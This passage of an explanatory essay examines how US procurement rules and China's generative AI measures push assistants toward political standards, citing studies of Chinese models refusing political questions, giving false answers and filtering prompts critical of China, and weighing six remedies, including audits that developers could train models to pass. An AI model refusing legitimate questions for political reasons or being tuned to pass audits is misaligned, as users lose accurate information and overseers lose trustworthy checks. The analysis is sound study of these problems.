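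Hickok wants closer scrutiny of vendors, while McSherry and Anex-Ries fear that officials will misuse such scrutiny. Fixed, public criteria would partly address both concerns, because vendors could not grade themselves leniently and officials could not change the test after seeing an answer they disliked.

There is little evidence so far that the order has made models defer to the president. America.gov, which runs on commercial models, contradicted him 14 months after he signed the order. That is only weak evidence on whether models have changed in subtler ways, or on how a developer would respond if a large contract were at risk.

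### China's rules on generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. Providers must take steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. They must also uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content, including content that harms the nation's image.

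Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. A provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

The main objection is that these rules extend China's censorship to AI. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the government makes companies responsible for restricting content and penalises those that fail. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table shows results for questions in Chinese.

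| Models | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 10% to 60% | 8% to 22% |
| Five American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

Some answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data or weaker technology could explain the gap. Training data probably contributes, since all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on less sensitive political topics, which weaker technology wouldn't explain. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, but censorship explains this pattern better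 than the alternatives.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the first kind and 18% of the second. For Kimi K3, the gap was 64 percentage points, and its developer's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before they reached the model. Ten of the 19 models had gaps of less than 10 points.

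This kind of filtering could raise trust in institutions without making it better calibrated, because users cannot take into account evidence against an official that they never hear. The US order is far narrower, since it covers only models the government buys and does not forbid criticism of the government. But both sets of rules require developers to meet a political standard as well as a standard of accuracy, and officials interpret the political standard.

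### Six remedies

Developers could reduce both reflexive deference and reflexive scepticism by changing how assistants present official claims. The table compares six proposals. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of them brings trust in a public body closer to its reliability, so the last column gives the nearest evidence from the studies described earlier.

| Remedy | Error it should reduce | Error it may increase | Nearest evidence |
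|---|---|---|---|
| Name the source and date | Relying on an official page that has changed | Accepting or rejecting a claim because of the agency's name | Indian health workers checked answers more carefully when a chatbot spoke for the health department |
| Show the evidence | Judging a claim only by who made it | Believing a detailed but wrong explanation | A course on election safeguards raised Republicans' belief in election integrity |
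| Report dissent in proportion | Deferring to a consensus that is weaker than it looks | Doubting a well-supported claim | People trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed their view, but nobody varied the proportion |
| Give the agency's track record | Treating reliable and unreliable agencies alike | Missing a reliable agency's rare mistakes | With feedback, people relied less on an adviser with a poor record, but many followed a good one into error |
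| Compare peer agencies | Deferring to one mistaken or politically controlled agency | Counting the same evidence twice | None |
| Publish audits | Trusting an assistant with a hidden bias | Trusting an assistant too much because it passed | Timoneda's audit found hidden differences between users, but did not test whether publishing them changed trust |

Naming the source and date is the easiest remedy, and for a page like the CDC's on autism, the date may matter more than the name. But this works only for documents the assistant retrieves, because a model can't name the source of a view it picked up in training. Even the website would often be a poor guide to the source, since only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

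Evidence gives users a reason to accept or reject a claim that doesn't depend on who made it. But most users can't tell good evidence from bad, and the fact-heavy answers that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive were also less accurate. So a short explanation with one or two facts that the assistant has checked is probably better than a long one.

If an assistant reports dissent in proportion to its support, the result depends on how it measures that support. In the years after 1998, Wakefield's claim about the MMR vaccine would have looked strong if judged by the number of newspaper articles repeating it, but weak if judged by the studies. Yet even a careful weighing of the evidence would have given little room to the few scientists who warned about BSE early on. Their warnings could still have been worth a sentence because the possible harm was so great.

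Track records would supply the r in the decision model, but a short record doesn't estimate it precisely enough. If independent checkers found that 19 of an agency's 20 statements were right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The assistant's check is worth following only if the rate is below 89%, which falls within that range. With the same share correct, it would take a little over 100 checked statements to be reasonably sure that the agency's rate was above 89%. Records can also become outdated, as the CDC's did on vaccines and autism, so an assistant should say how the agency produced a statement as well as give its record.

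Comparing agencies helps most when they work independently. Suppose two agencies are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and they agree, they have a 99.7% chance of being right. If one copies the other, the chance stays at 95%. Real agencies fall between these two cases.

Audits are the only one of the six remedies aimed mainly at the assistant, and their reliability depends on who carries them out. A developer testing its own model has a reason to choose easy questions, and a government may reward agreement with its own views. Independent researchers should use new questions each time, so that developers cannot train a model to pass, and should include true and false official claims from governments of different parties.

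Audits would be more useful if developers also disclosed what governments had asked them to change. Vought's guidance lets an agency ask a vendor about changes made to comply with other governments' rules. It does not list changes made to satisfy the US government, the changes American users would most need to know about when they ask whether to believe a US agency.
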